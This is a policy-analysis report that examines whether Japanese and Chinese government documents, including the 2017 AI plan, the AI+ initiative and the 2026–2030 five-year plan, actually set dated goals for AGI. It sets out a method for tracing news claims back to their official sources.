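Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported on 25 November that the Japanese government would write an aim of becoming the leading AI nation after the United States and China into its three main national security documents, which it planned to revise by the end of the year. Officials had presented an outline to an LDP meeting and obtained broad approval, but in early December this was still a plan. The reported aim is a ranking with no target year, and Japan could achieve it whether or not anyone had built AGI.

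### Moonshot Goal 3

The Japanese goal closest to AGI predates all of these. In January 2020 the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, a government body that the prime minister chairs, adopted the first goals of the Moonshot Research and Development Program, which funds ambitious, high-risk research. Goal 3 is to create, by 2050, AI robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings, become more intelligent and act alongside people.

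The programme breaks this into three aims for 2050. Researchers are to develop robots that people feel at ease with and that match or exceed human physical abilities. They are also to develop systems that make important scientific discoveries by thinking and acting on their own, and robots that make their own decisions in places where people can hardly work. The programme sets easier versions of these aims for 2030, such as robots that behave well under certain conditions and that more than 90% of people feel comfortable with.

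Japan has an official goal that sets a year and compares robots with human beings, but the comparison is with human bodies. The goal's aim for scientific discovery is closer to AGI, and a machine that fully achieved it would meet some of the looser definitions. But the aim covers only natural science, and such a machine might be unable to do most other work. The council has considerable authority, but it adopted the goal as a direction for funding research. Some of the programme's projects are expected to fail, and neither of the cabinet's AI plans mentions the goal. Goal 3 is therefore a dated research goal for autonomous robots, though someone looking for early signs of national interest in AGI would have good reason to follow it.

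### Tracing a news claim to its source

News reports usually give the correct number and year but are vague about who set them. The robot target is a convenient example because every step in tracing who set it is public.

1. **Find a named document, meeting or official.** CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) attributed the target to "the government", which could mean the cabinet or a single ministry. Ticong (2026), in *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*, named a revised robotics strategy and the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa. If no report names anything, the claim is unverified.

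2. **Search for the title and the number in the original language.** Japanese writes 10 million as 1,000万, so the useful search is for that figure together with AIロボティクス戦略, preferably on government websites. Chinese central documents carry a serial number whose first characters identify the issuer, such as 国发 for the State Council and 国办发 for its General Office.

3. **Read the front page for the issuer, the date and the stage.** The Japanese labels to look for are 素案 (rough draft), 案 (draft), 閣議決定 (cabinet decision) and 一部変更 (partly amended). A Chinese draft for comment is a 征求意见稿. Drafts do change. The draft of Japan's second AI plan describes what officials would do if a privacy bill passed, while the final version cites the bill as an enacted law.

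4. **Compare versions if there are several.** The goals in another version of the robotics strategy's outline, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, do not include the 10 million robots, so the ministries probably added the figure in the May revision. Anyone who found only that version might have accused the newspapers of inventing it.

5. **Check whether a higher body has adopted the goal, and in what words.** A cabinet that cites a strategy has not necessarily taken on every number in it.

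6. **Read the sentence itself in the original.** Official translations are often provisional, and the English version of Japan's second plan warns readers to consult the Japanese. Its footnote on investment shows why. In English, all three of its figures, 23.1, 10.5 and 68.0 trillion yen, appear to be for semiconductors, which would make more than 100 trillion. In the Japanese draft they are separate sums for vertical AI, physical AI and semiconductors, so the chips account for 68 trillion.

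7. **Restate the claim with the issuer in it.** "Japan will have 10 million AI robots by 2040" becomes "Japanese ministries aim to have about 10 million AI robots in use in Japan by 2040".

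## What the target year is attached to

Many policy documents set goals for 2030 on one page and mention general AI on another. A reader may combine the two into "general AI by 2030", although no sentence in the document connects them. This is probably the most common error in reports of government AGI deadlines, and it can happen even when the translation is accurate.

People usually turn a target date for AI leadership into one for AGI in small steps. "Lead the world in AI by 2030" becomes "overtake the United States by 2030", and because American companies say they are racing to build AGI, 2030 then looks like a date for AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, opens by quoting OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". The believer then cites the State Council's 2030 goal for AI innovation as evidence of a race to AGI. The sceptic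 replies that being "all in on AI" is different from racing to AGI, since Beijing's priorities when it set that goal were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. OpenAI's claim and the State Council's goal are both about who is ahead, and neither gives a year for AGI.

### Finding what has to happen by the date

A reader can find the sentence that contains the year and ask what would have to be true by then for officials to claim success. In AI plans the answer is usually a rank, an amount of industrial output, a level of adoption, progress in research, or something that AI can do. The reader can then ask whether the country could meet the goal if nobody had built AGI, or miss it even after building AGI.

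| What the year applies to | Invented example | Could a country meet it without AGI? | Could it build AGI and still miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | "Reach a world-leading level in AI" | Yes, if no rival has AGI either | Yes, if a rival got there first |
| Output | "An AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan" | Yes | Yes, if AGI earned little at first |
| Adoption | "90% of firms use AI" | Yes | Yes, if few firms had access to it |
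| Research | "Major breakthroughs in AI theory" | Yes | Hardly |
| Capability | "AI that can do any office job" | Depends on the capability | Depends on the capability |

An AGI target must be a capability goal, and the capability must amount to human-level ability in all areas. Japan's goal of building robots that match human physical abilities by 2050 is a dated capability goal, but the capability is not AGI.

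Research goals are the hardest to classify. A government that aims for a "major breakthrough" by a given year might mean AGI, which would certainly count as one. But a new training method might count too, and officials can decide afterwards which results were major.

A target year normally applies to the sentence it appears in and any bullet points beneath it. It does not apply to a list of research topics in another chapter unless the drafters connect the two, for example by ordering ministries to complete the listed tasks by that year.

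The target year is also weak evidence of when officials expect a technology to arrive, because China's planners take most of their dates from the political calendar. Five-year plans end in 2020, 2025 and 2030. The Communist Party had already set deadlines of 2020 for a "moderately prosperous society" and 2035 for "basically realizing socialist modernization", and the State Council's AI documents link their 2020 and 2035 goals to these slogans.

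### The 2017 plan's three dates

The State Council's 2017 AI plan is the usual source for the claim that China has a 2030 deadline. Its strategic goals, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), come in three steps:

- By 2020, China's AI was to keep pace with the most advanced in the world. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan, and related industries 1 trillion.
- By 2025, China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications. The core industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan, and related industries 5 trillion.
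- By 2030, China's theories, technologies and applications should reach world-leading levels, making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center". The core industry is to exceed 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the exchange rate of the time), and related industries 10 trillion.

Each step also includes progress on laws and ethical norms.

The plan's 2030 goal concerns China's standing in AI, not what any machine can do, and it may be less ambitious than the English suggests. The Chinese text has 世界主要人工智能创新中心, in which 主要 can mean "main" or "major". The plan uses the same word earlier in 世界主要发达国家, which DigiChina translates as "the world's major developed countries". If 主要 has the same sense in both places, the goal is for China to become a major AI innovation centre, alongside others. The nearby phrase about occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology favours the more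 ambitious translation. Chinese has no articles, so the grammar does not settle which is meant.

The translators doubted at the time that such a rank had a clear meaning. In the analysis accompanying their translation, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster pointed out that a Chinese company might build the world's best language software for Chinese users and still be unable to sell it in other languages (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*). A country could therefore lead in some parts of AI and trail in others.

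The output targets also give no sign that planners expected AGI. Under them, the core industry would grow by roughly 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year from 2025 to 2030, while growth in related industries would slow from about 38% a year to 15%. These rates are only a rough guide to what planners expected, because the targets are minimums and officials often choose numbers they are sure of reaching. Still, planners who thought human-level AI would arrive late in the decade would probably have expected growth to speed up.

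The remaining candidates are the plan's dated research goals. The 2020 goals include "important progress" in several fields, including big data intelligence (systems that extract knowledge from large amounts of data). The 2030 goals call for "major breakthroughs" in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. The 2025 goals come closest to naming a capability, since they call for breakthroughs in AI that has "autonomous learning ability". But learning without human instruction is only one part of human-level intelligence, and narrow systems can do it. In October 2017, three months after the plan came out, DeepMind described a program that had taught itself the board game Go from the rules alone.

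### The one phrase on general AI

The disputed term, 通用人工智能, appears once in the plan, in a box of basic theory research topics that comes after the strategic goals. The box groups the topics under eight headings. The last of the five topics under the first heading, big data intelligence, is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI".

An English reader who searched DigiChina's translation for "general AI" would not find this line, because the translators rendered it as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". "Data models" looks like a mistake, since the original has 数学 (mathematics), which resembles 数据 (data). "Common" is easier to defend, because the drafters also used 通用 for general-purpose chips, for software of all kinds and for standards shared by civilian and military users. The four translators were specialists in Chinese technology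 policy, and they evidently did not think the line announced an AGI programme. Their analysis does not mention AGI.

Some evidence also supports the stronger translation. Hannas and Chang told Kuo that the AI researcher Pei Wang originally proposed the Chinese term as an equivalent of AGI. A scientist who helped draft the plan could well have known this and used the term in that sense.

The position of the phrase supports the weaker reading, though not decisively. The drafters divided basic theory into work with "clear applied objectives" and work that might bring about a paradigm change in AI. They put big data intelligence in the first group, and brain-inspired computing, quantum computing and advanced machine learning in the second. If by general AI they had meant a machine with human-level intelligence, they would naturally have put it in the second group.

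Even if the phrase means AGI, it does not set a goal. The verb before the list is "research" (研究), so China can follow the instruction by funding mathematicians, whether or not they succeed. The phrase does not appear in the description of the plan's flagship research project, which covers big data intelligence among other fields.

The phrase also has no date. The plan ends in 2030, but that doesn't make everything in it due by then, because the drafters told the responsible bodies to set the timetable for individual tasks in separate annual and phased plans. If the phrase took a year from the strategic goals, 2020 would be the better candidate, since only the 2020 step names big data intelligence. The goal would then be "important progress" on theory by 2020, which nobody reports as China's AGI deadline.

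### The case that the plan announced AGI

The best-known argument on the other side comes from *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a 2023 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) paper. In it, Hannas, Chang and two colleagues wrote that China announced in the 2017 plan that it intended to create AGI. In their reading, the State Council saw brain-inspired AI as a path to general AI, which would give China the advantage of moving first and was "a key to dominating world AI".

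CSET cites the plan as a whole in its note, and it is hard to find a passage that matches its description. The plan's drafters wanted a "first-mover advantage" in developing AI, but not specifically in general AI. They mentioned brain-inspired AI many times without calling it a path to 通用人工智能 (general AI). CSET's description is therefore best read as an interpretation of the plan's overall ambition.

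Other passages give that interpretation some support. The drafters called for sensing that surpasses human abilities, AI with a strong capacity to generalize, and brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning. They also wanted hybrid intelligence whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This is the only place where they compare thinking with a human standard, and it is better evidence of an interest in AGI than the disputed phrase.

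The plan calls for major breakthroughs by 2030 in fields that include hybrid intelligence, but that does not make this standard of human-level thinking a target for 2030. The plan uses "hybrid intelligence" to mean people combined with machines, and its box of research topics specifies that "the human is in the loop". A doctor working with a diagnostic program may outperform any doctor working alone, but that does not make the program an AGI. The word "approach" also allows the system to fall short of human level, and a breakthrough in a field need not achieve everything its researchers hope for.

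CSET's researchers wrote of an intent to create AGI but gave no year, so their claim is more limited than some uses of it. Most of their study concerns 850 scientific papers, published mainly between 2018 and 2022, on subjects they judged to be precursors to AGI. The papers are evidence that Chinese scientists were working on these subjects, but they cannot show that the State Council had ordered the scientists to succeed, or to do so by a particular date.

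The Jamestown Foundation goes further than CSET in one respect, describing "generalizable intelligence" in the plan as "a core research target and policy horizon". "Core" is a strong word for one topic listed in a box. Later in the same article, Matthew Johnson writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能. That is not quite right, but the mistake suggests that the term had little prominence.

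By contrast, Chan describes the plan as promoting this research "once in passing". The consultancy Sinolytics translates the term as AGI but concludes that the central government has not formally made AGI a policy goal, and that the plan only lists AGI theory as a research topic. In the LessWrong thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the commenter who questioned the translation relied on an article whose title denies that the 2017 plan included "a goal of building AGI".

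There are two objections to CSET's reading. The first is that the term may mean only general-purpose AI, and the evidence on this is mixed. The second is that the phrase names a research topic with no date, so the 2017 plan contains no dated AGI goal under either translation. On the scale of six findings, the plan rates "research direction" if the term means AGI and "no mention" if it does not.

Rogier Creemers, another of the translators, gave a further reason not to rely heavily on a single phrase. In his part of the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, he wrote that drafters had clearly included several phrases to soothe officials in a bureaucracy that runs on consensus, rather than to affect policy. He compared the plan to a wish list for Santa and contrasted it with the American Moon landing, which had a simple, clear objective. He did not think the plan was empty, since officials had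 spent political capital on it and would spend a good deal of money. But the plan differs from a dated AGI target because it lacks a single clear objective.

### The AI+ milestones

The AI+ initiative of August 2025 sets newer target years, mostly for the use of AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a 2027 goal of broad and deep integration of AI with six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The "intelligent economy" is also to be a major source of growth by 2030, and by 2035 China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

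The two percentages are rather loose adoption targets. The State Council does not specify whether they refer to people, companies or devices. The smart devices it wants to promote include connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, household devices and wearables, so replacing an old phone might well count towards the target. It also sets no minimum ability for the agents, so China could reach 90% with agents no better than those of 2025. China could also build AGI in a laboratory while most of the population had no agent.

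The 2035 goal is the vaguest of the three and has no number. A smart society might include AGI, but the areas the State Council describes, such as teaching, elder care, farm machinery and disaster warning, do not require it. Officials could reasonably declare the new stage reached once ordinary AI is in wide use.

The nearest thing to AGI research is in a separate section on supporting capabilities, where the State Council promises support for "multi-path technology exploration and underlying model architecture innovation", along with more efficient training and better handling of complex tasks. Scientists who think that today's language models cannot lead to AGI would welcome that promise, because they want other approaches to get funding, but it has no year attached. The State Council also calls for systems to assess what models can do, but it does not set a level for models to reach by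 2030 or 2035.

Chan notes that the initiative makes no direct reference to AGI. Treating its years as AGI target dates therefore requires inferring the AGI goal itself, which is a bigger leap than connecting two parts of the 2017 plan. The Jamestown Foundation makes this inference, arguing that the State Council's directions on agents and foundation models in effect made "applied AGI" a benchmark of national modernization.

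### When ministries inherit a date

Central plans lead to ministry plans, which can attach the same year to a different goal. China's 2017 AI plan, issued by the State Council, set 2020 as the year for keeping pace with the world's best AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then issued a three-year action plan for 2018 to 2020, partly to implement the 2017 plan. According to DigiChina's *Translation* of that document, the ministry concentrated on combining AI with manufacturing, so 2020 became the end date of an industrial programme. The ministry's target for computing capacity, announced in September 2026, shares the year 2030 with the 2017 plan but applies it to hardware.

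A ministry document may open by promising to implement the 2017 plan. That reference only gives the ministry's authority for acting, and the ministry's own sentences show what is due and when. A reader who believes the 2017 plan contains an AGI goal may mistakenly assume that the ministry is now carrying out that goal.

A report that "China wants AGI by 2030" should therefore state what the year applies to. An accurate report would say that China aims to have world-leading AI by 2030, with smart devices and AI agents in very wide use. The table applies the same check to each date and to the undated passages that people most often attach to these dates.

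| Document | Year | What the year applies to | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | 2020 | Keeping pace with the world's best; core industry above 150 billion yuan; progress in theory | No |
| 2017 AI plan | 2025 | World-leading level in some areas; core industry above 400 billion yuan; breakthroughs in theory and autonomous learning | No |
| 2017 AI plan | 2030 | World-leading level overall; "primary AI innovation center"; core industry above 1 trillion yuan; breakthroughs in four named fields | No |
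| 2017 AI plan | None | Research on mathematical models and theories of general AI | Possibly, but only as a research topic |
| 2017 AI plan | None | Human-machine systems that approach or exceed human intelligence | No, because people are part of the system |
| Industry ministry action plan | 2020 | Combining AI with manufacturing | No |
| AI+ initiative | 2027 | Integration with six fields; over 70% adoption of smart devices and agents | No |
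| AI+ initiative | 2030 | Over 90% adoption; AI as a major source of growth | No |
| AI+ initiative | 2035 | An intelligent economy and smart society | No |
| AI+ initiative | None | Research on new model architectures | Not named, though it could contribute |
| Industry ministry computing target | 2030 | 9,800 EFLOPS of computing capacity for AI | No |

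## China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 and its sentence on general AI

The LessWrong dispute is over half a sentence, 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI"), in the outline of China's 15th five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The outline seems to be the highest-ranking state document to use the disputed term. What the phrase obliges anyone to do depends partly on how a five-year plan works, because some lines make officials answerable for a number while others leave them free to do almost anything.

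### How a goal reaches officials

Party leaders settle the direction of a five-year plan before the government writes it. In January 2025 the Politburo set up a drafting group led by Xi Jinping. In his explanation to the Central Committee, Xi said the leadership had sent six teams to 12 provinces and regions, had central bodies study 35 topics, and invited comments online. Officials condensed more than 3 million comments into about 1,500 suggestions. The Central Committee adopted the resulting Recommendations on 23 October 2025 (中共中央, 2025).

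The State Council turned the Recommendations into a detailed draft outline and submitted it to the National People's Congress on 5 March 2026. NPC Observer (2026), a website that follows the legislature, posted a copy with a note on the front page that the version Xinhua publishes after the session takes precedence. The difference hardly matters for the line on general AI, which remained in the adopted plan published on 12 March. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) had reported the line from the draft on 5 March.

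The last two chapters of the plan describe what happens next. In the full English translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the steps are roughly these:

1. Ministries write national plans for particular sectors and regions. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, checks that they fit the five-year plan before they go to the Central Committee or the State Council for approval.
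2. Provinces write their own plans, which the commission also checks, and guide cities and counties in writing theirs.
3. Each annual plan takes over the main indicators and some of the tasks. The premier also presents the year's priorities every March in the Government Work Report.
4. Officials evaluate progress halfway through and at the end. The results go to the Central Committee first, and then to the legislature or its standing committee.
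5. Regions and departments account for their progress in work reports to the Central Committee, and the party assesses its officials partly on results.

After an evaluation, the State Council can also propose changes to the plan, which need the Central Committee's agreement and the approval of the legislature's standing committee. A dated AGI target could therefore still be added before 2030, most obviously after the mid-term evaluation, which normally falls in the third year.

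Most of the plan's detail comes after its adoption. *China Bulletin* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a wave of provincial and local plans, targets and reviews, and notes that local governments have traditionally had some room to adapt central guidance. A vague line in the outline can therefore gain a number and a responsible office a few months later, or disappear because nobody at lower levels takes it up.

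### Binding and expected indicators

Chapter 3 of the plan contains a table of 20 main indicators, eight binding (约束性) and 12 expected (预期性). According to Chapter 62, the government divides responsibility for achieving binding indicators among particular regions and departments. For expected indicators, officials are to create favourable policies and laws, and the result depends largely on companies and households. EUCLERA translates 预期性 as "anticipatory" in the table and "indicative" in Chapter 62, which could suggest that there are three classes.

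| Field | Expected by 2030 | Binding by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | GDP growth in a "reasonable range"; labour productivity growing faster than GDP; 71% of residents in towns and cities | None |
| Innovation | R&D spending up more than 7% a year; over 22 high-value invention patents per 10,000 people; core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP | None |
| Wellbeing | Urban unemployment below 5.5%; incomes rising in step with GDP; 3.7 doctors and 5.1 nurses per 1,000 people; nursing beds at 73% of places in elderly care homes; nursery enrolment up 6 percentage points; life expectancy of 80 | 11.7 years of schooling among working-age people |
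| Environment | None | CO₂ per unit of GDP down 17%; 25% of energy from non-fossil sources; fine particles below 27 micrograms per cubic metre; 85% of surface water at Grade III or better; 25.8% forest cover |
| Security | None | Capacity to produce about 725 million tonnes of grain and energy equal to 5.8 billion tonnes of coal |

None of the plan's 20 indicators measures what AI can do, and only one directly concerns digital technology. Core digital industries, which include telecoms, software and electronics manufacturing, are to grow from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. This is an expected indicator, and China could reach the target by selling more phones and cloud storage. AI will probably also contribute to the figures for research spending and patents, but so will every other branch of science.

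AGI's absence from the table is weaker evidence against an AGI goal than it looks, because the table does not name any individual technology. Even chips, which are among the government's most urgent concerns, are not in it. Binding indicators also suit quantities that Beijing can divide among provinces, such as emissions cuts, and it is hard to see how AGI could be divided that way. Leaders who badly wanted AGI by 2030 would probably have put that goal elsewhere in the plan.

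The rest of the plan is more informative, because the drafters set numbers outside the table where they wanted them. The plan calls for 500,000 base stations for an advanced form of 5G, about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power in operation, and a mechanization rate above 80% in crop farming. Chapters 12 to 14, which deal with AI and data, contain no such numbers, not even the AI+ initiative's adoption percentages. Those percentages were never firm targets, as Arcesati argued in *China's next five-year bet on AI* before the plan came out. She regards them as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts, and expects sector and provincial plans to provide the detail.

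The lack of a target is also a poor way to predict what China will achieve. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University points out in DigiChina's forum that China added about 950 gigawatts of solar power between 2021 and 2025, far exceeding its plan for those years. Chinese companies could likewise make great progress towards AGI by 2030 without any official asking for it.

### The sentence and the text around it

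The full sentence is in Section 2 of Chapter 12, which covers AI models and algorithms: 鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新，探索通用人工智能发展路径。 This means China is to encourage technical innovation in fields such as multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence (many machines or programs working together), and to explore development paths for general AI.

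EUCLERA translates the last part as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese has no word for "actively" or "towards". Both additions are natural in English, but together they make it sound as if China is starting to work towards a defined goal. USCC's staff read the phrase as a call for "multiple pathways", which is possible but not certain, since Chinese nouns have no plural form.

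AI as a whole is far more prominent than in the previous plan, from 2021. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions, up from six, according to DigiChina. But most of the additional text is about using AI. A box in Chapter 13 lists the six fields of the AI+ initiative, with items such as AI-assisted teachers, health assistants for local clinics and better forecasts of wind and solar output. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that the focus is on adoption across the economy, with AI as a "general-purpose technology". Economists use this term for inventions, such as electricity, that spread into every industry, and it does not imply AGI.

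The Government Work Report, which went to the legislature on the same day as the draft plan, does not mention AGI. Xinhua's summary of its AI content covers a wider AI+ initiative, faster uptake of smart devices and agents, and large-scale commercial use in key sectors. The omission shows that general AI was not a task for 2026. It is weaker evidence about later years, because a list of one year's priorities would seldom include research into new approaches. The work reports from 2027 onwards are worth checking for the term.

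### Three readings

In a note for Trivium China, Kendra Schaefer calls the sentence the first explicit, though cautious, reference to AGI in a major national policy document. She suggests that Beijing may be cautious because it isn't convinced that making today's models larger is the only route to more general AI, or because it is reluctant to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

Schaefer's claim that it was the first is too strong. The State Council's 2017 AI plan, a major national policy document, had already used 通用人工智能, as had the Politburo's readout of April 2023. Defending the claim on the grounds that the term had a looser meaning in those years would require evidence that its meaning had changed by 2026. The 2026 to 2030 plan does seem to be the first five-year plan outline to use the term. The term has also gained a little status by moving from a box of research topics into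 the main text of a document that the legislature adopts.

Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's forum, sees a longer-term interest in general-purpose AI. She argues that the word "pathways" implies a goal some years away, and that officials thought it worth including in a five-year plan but not pressing enough for the one-year work report. In her view, Beijing has told researchers that the pursuit is worthwhile without staking the country's future on it. This reading fits the verb and the work report well, but it fits less well with her translation of the term as "general-purpose AI". China already had plenty of general-purpose AI in March 2026, so if that were all the drafters meant, they would have had little reason to place it years in the future. Her account makes more sense if the term refers to something that does not exist yet.

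The LessWrong thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* offers the boldest reading, claiming that the plan will commit state resources to AGI through provincial leaders' promotion criteria. That mechanism is real, and Schaefer describes in the same DigiChina forum how local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often with little regard for whether anyone needed them or the local grid could power them.

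However, those officials were chasing targets that their superiors could check. Chapter 62 calls for regions and departments to produce implementation measures that are practical and "assessable", but nobody can easily assess whether Hunan has explored general AI enough. A governor who wanted promotion would do better to pursue something measurable, such as opening a robot factory. Paul Triolo also says in the forum that five-year plans long ago became high-level guidance rather than plans in the old sense. The sentence on general AI may well help scientists who apply for grants, since they can now cite the five-year plan in support of such work, but this effect is much smaller than that of committing state resources to building AGI.

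### The sentence under the five questions

**It remains unclear whether the wording means AI at human level in every area.** The plan's next sentence calls for 通用大模型 and industry-specific models to develop together, where 通用 clearly means "general-purpose". An article on the 2026–2030 period in the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2024) used the plan's term for general AI to describe a stage that AI had already entered, with large models as its main example. USCC staff define the plan's general AI only as a system that is broadly capable across many uses, although the commission had urged Congress to fund an AGI programme two years earlier.

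On the other side, Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the phrase as "artificial general intelligence". Also, without the word "general", the drafters would be asking the country to explore development paths for AI, which would be odd in a plan that already calls for using AI in schools, clinics and power grids. They probably meant something beyond existing products. But the text gives no level of performance, so it is unclear whether it would have to match people at everything.

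**Can the issuing body commit the national government?** Yes, because the legislature adopted the plan, following guidelines set by the Central Committee. The sentence meets this test better than any of the local measures on general AI.

The plan does not set 2030 as a date for achieving general AI. The case for attaching that year is stronger here than it was for the 2017 plan, because the tasks in a five-year plan are meant for those five years. But the task here is to "explore development paths for general AI", and officials could do that by 2030 with a few research projects and a conference, without achieving general AI.

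**Does the wording commit the government to achieving it?** No, as a comparison with other verbs in the plan makes clear.

| Subject | What the drafters want | What officials would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, basic software and other key technologies | "Decisive breakthroughs", through "unconventional measures" | A breakthrough |
| 5G-Advanced | Build 500,000 base stations | 500,000 base stations |
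| AI theory and core AI technologies | Accelerate breakthroughs (加快突破) | Faster progress |
| Multimodal AI, agents, embodied and swarm intelligence | Encourage innovation (鼓励) | Some encouragement |
| General AI | Explore development paths (探索) | Some exploration |
| Spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren | Explore their introduction (探索) | Some exploration |

The most telling contrast is with chips, which the drafters wrote about with a determination they did not show for general AI. An article published alongside the plan in *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, discussed what "unconventional measures" might involve. Trivium China reports that the article cited the American and European chip acts as examples of governments using legislation, large subsidies and localization rules.

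As the school holidays show, planners usually use "explore" in these documents for ideas that they would like someone to try, and which they may later extend or drop. A successful trial can lead to a national policy, but planners do not promise a result by using the word.

**Do resources, responsibility and conduct match?** The sentence on general AI names no budget, responsible body or measure of progress. Two other lines in Chapter 12 could support an AGI effort. One calls for feasibility studies on ultra-large computing clusters, and the other for a system to evaluate what models can do. But companies with purely commercial aims would want both. The evaluation system still deserves attention because a government with an AGI target would need a way to tell whether it had met it.

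The sentence is therefore rated "research direction" if the term means AGI and "no mention" if it does not. The 2017 plan received the same rating, and the main change since then is the document's rank.

### A brain-inspired system in Chapter 8

A line in Chapter 8 comes at least as close to mentioning AGI as the sentence in Chapter 12, which Costigan wrote was the closest the plan came. In a box on breakthroughs in frontier science, the item on brain research ends with a call to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", in EUCLERA's translation. Brain-inspired AI imitates how neurons work, in its software, its chips or both.

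"Build" is a much firmer verb than "explore". The issuing body is the same, and the line is in a list of tasks for a plan that ends in 2030. If "general intelligence" meant human-level ability, this would be at least an undated goal, and someone who treated 2030 as the deadline for every task in the plan could call it a dated one. The wording also seems more ambitious than in the previous plan, where the corresponding item covered only research and development on brain-inspired computing and on linking brains with machines.

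It is unclear what kind of system the sentence means. The rest of the item covers how the brain works, tools for detecting and regulating neural activity, and treatments for brain diseases. A separate item on AI in the same box lists chips, software, model architectures, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and data governance, but doesn't mention general intelligence. A government that intended to build AGI within five years would be very unlikely to leave it out of the AI item and put it at the end of one on neuroscience.

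Scientists in this field also use grand terms for quite limited machines. In 2019 a team at Tsinghua University published a *Nature* paper on a brain-inspired chip with "artificial general intelligence" in its title. The team demonstrated the chip by having it control a riderless bicycle. A "general intelligence system" could similarly be a platform for running several kinds of brain-like model.

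That seems the more likely meaning, but the line needs more checking. A reader should start with the Chinese verb, because EUCLERA's translators strengthened the sentence in Chapter 12, and then look for a project description or call for proposals that specifies what the system has to do. The line is also more likely than the sentence on general AI to get funding and an institute responsible for it, because it appears in a box of specific projects. The forum commenter's argument about state resources would have been stronger if it had been about this line.

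### Plans issued since March

The same commenter predicted that more concrete policy documents would follow within months, so the argument can be checked against them. On 31 July 2026 Chongqing, a municipality with the rank of a province, issued *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (重庆市人民政府, 2026), an AI plan for the same five years. It cites the city's own five-year plan as one of its bases, so it shows how national priorities reach the local level.

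Chongqing's headline goals for 2030 include more than 250 billion yuan in output from the core industries of the "intelligent economy" and more than 90% adoption of new smart devices and agents, the same rate as in the national AI+ initiative. The city also wants "major breakthroughs" in key technologies, but doesn't specify them. In turning national AI policy into figures that a local official could be judged on, Chongqing set targets for output and adoption.

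At the national level, the industry ministry's September target adds a number and a year to the plan's passage on computing power, but it does not specify an AI capability.

These are only two of the many documents that follow from a five-year plan, and a national plan for the AI sector would matter more than either. The wording to look for is 通用人工智能 in the same sentence as 到2030年 ("by 2030") and a verb such as 实现 ("achieve") or 建成 ("complete"). Chinese implementation plans often list the responsible departments in brackets after each task, so a serious goal would probably be followed by a ministry's name.

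## Money, institutions and accountability behind a goal

A government that intends to meet a dated technical goal usually puts a body in charge of it, funds the work, defines success, sets milestones and reports on them. Readers can use these signs to judge the Chinese spending that commentators have linked to AGI.

### Landing on the Moon by 2030

China's plan to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030 has nearly all of these marks. The China Manned Space Agency runs the programme, and Wang Xiang is its chief designer. David reports in *China shakes up its space programs to land astronauts on the moon* that the agency announced in May 2026 it was merging its crewed lunar work and the robotic Chang'e probes into a single programme.

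The agency has also chosen a method, which Wang presented at a symposium in Beijing (Xinhua, *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing*, 2026). One rocket will launch the Lanyue lander and another the Mengzhou spacecraft, and the two craft will dock in lunar orbit. Two of the three astronauts will then go down to the surface and return. Success is easy to define because it requires people to walk on the Moon and come home.

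The milestones are public too. CGTN (2026) listed the tests completed by February 2026. *China Plans “Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous” to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (Smith, 2026) describes a slide from Wang's presentation that gives the later dates.

| When | Milestone |
|---|---|
| By February 2026 | Two escape tests of Mengzhou, a landing and take-off test of Lanyue, engine firings and a low-altitude flight of the Long March-10 rocket |
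| 2027 | Mengzhou flies to Earth orbit without a crew |
| 2028 | Lanyue lands on the Moon without a crew |
| 2029 | Full rehearsal without a crew, with two launches and a lunar landing |
| 2030 | Crewed landing |

The agency reports on its progress at press conferences. On 24 November 2026 its spokesman, Zhang Jingbo, said the next steps were a joint exercise with a rocket and Mengzhou at the launch site, then a test flight of the Long March-10, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026). A space agency speaking through state media may be slow to admit delays, but outsiders can watch for the launches. If Lanyue has not landed on the Moon by the end of 2028, they will know the programme is late.

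The evidence is weakest on the budget, because the agency's November update gave no cost and China does not seem to publish a total for the landing. The rockets and spacecraft are still good evidence that someone is paying for the work. A missing budget figure therefore matters much less when the hardware is visible than when there is no other evidence of funding.

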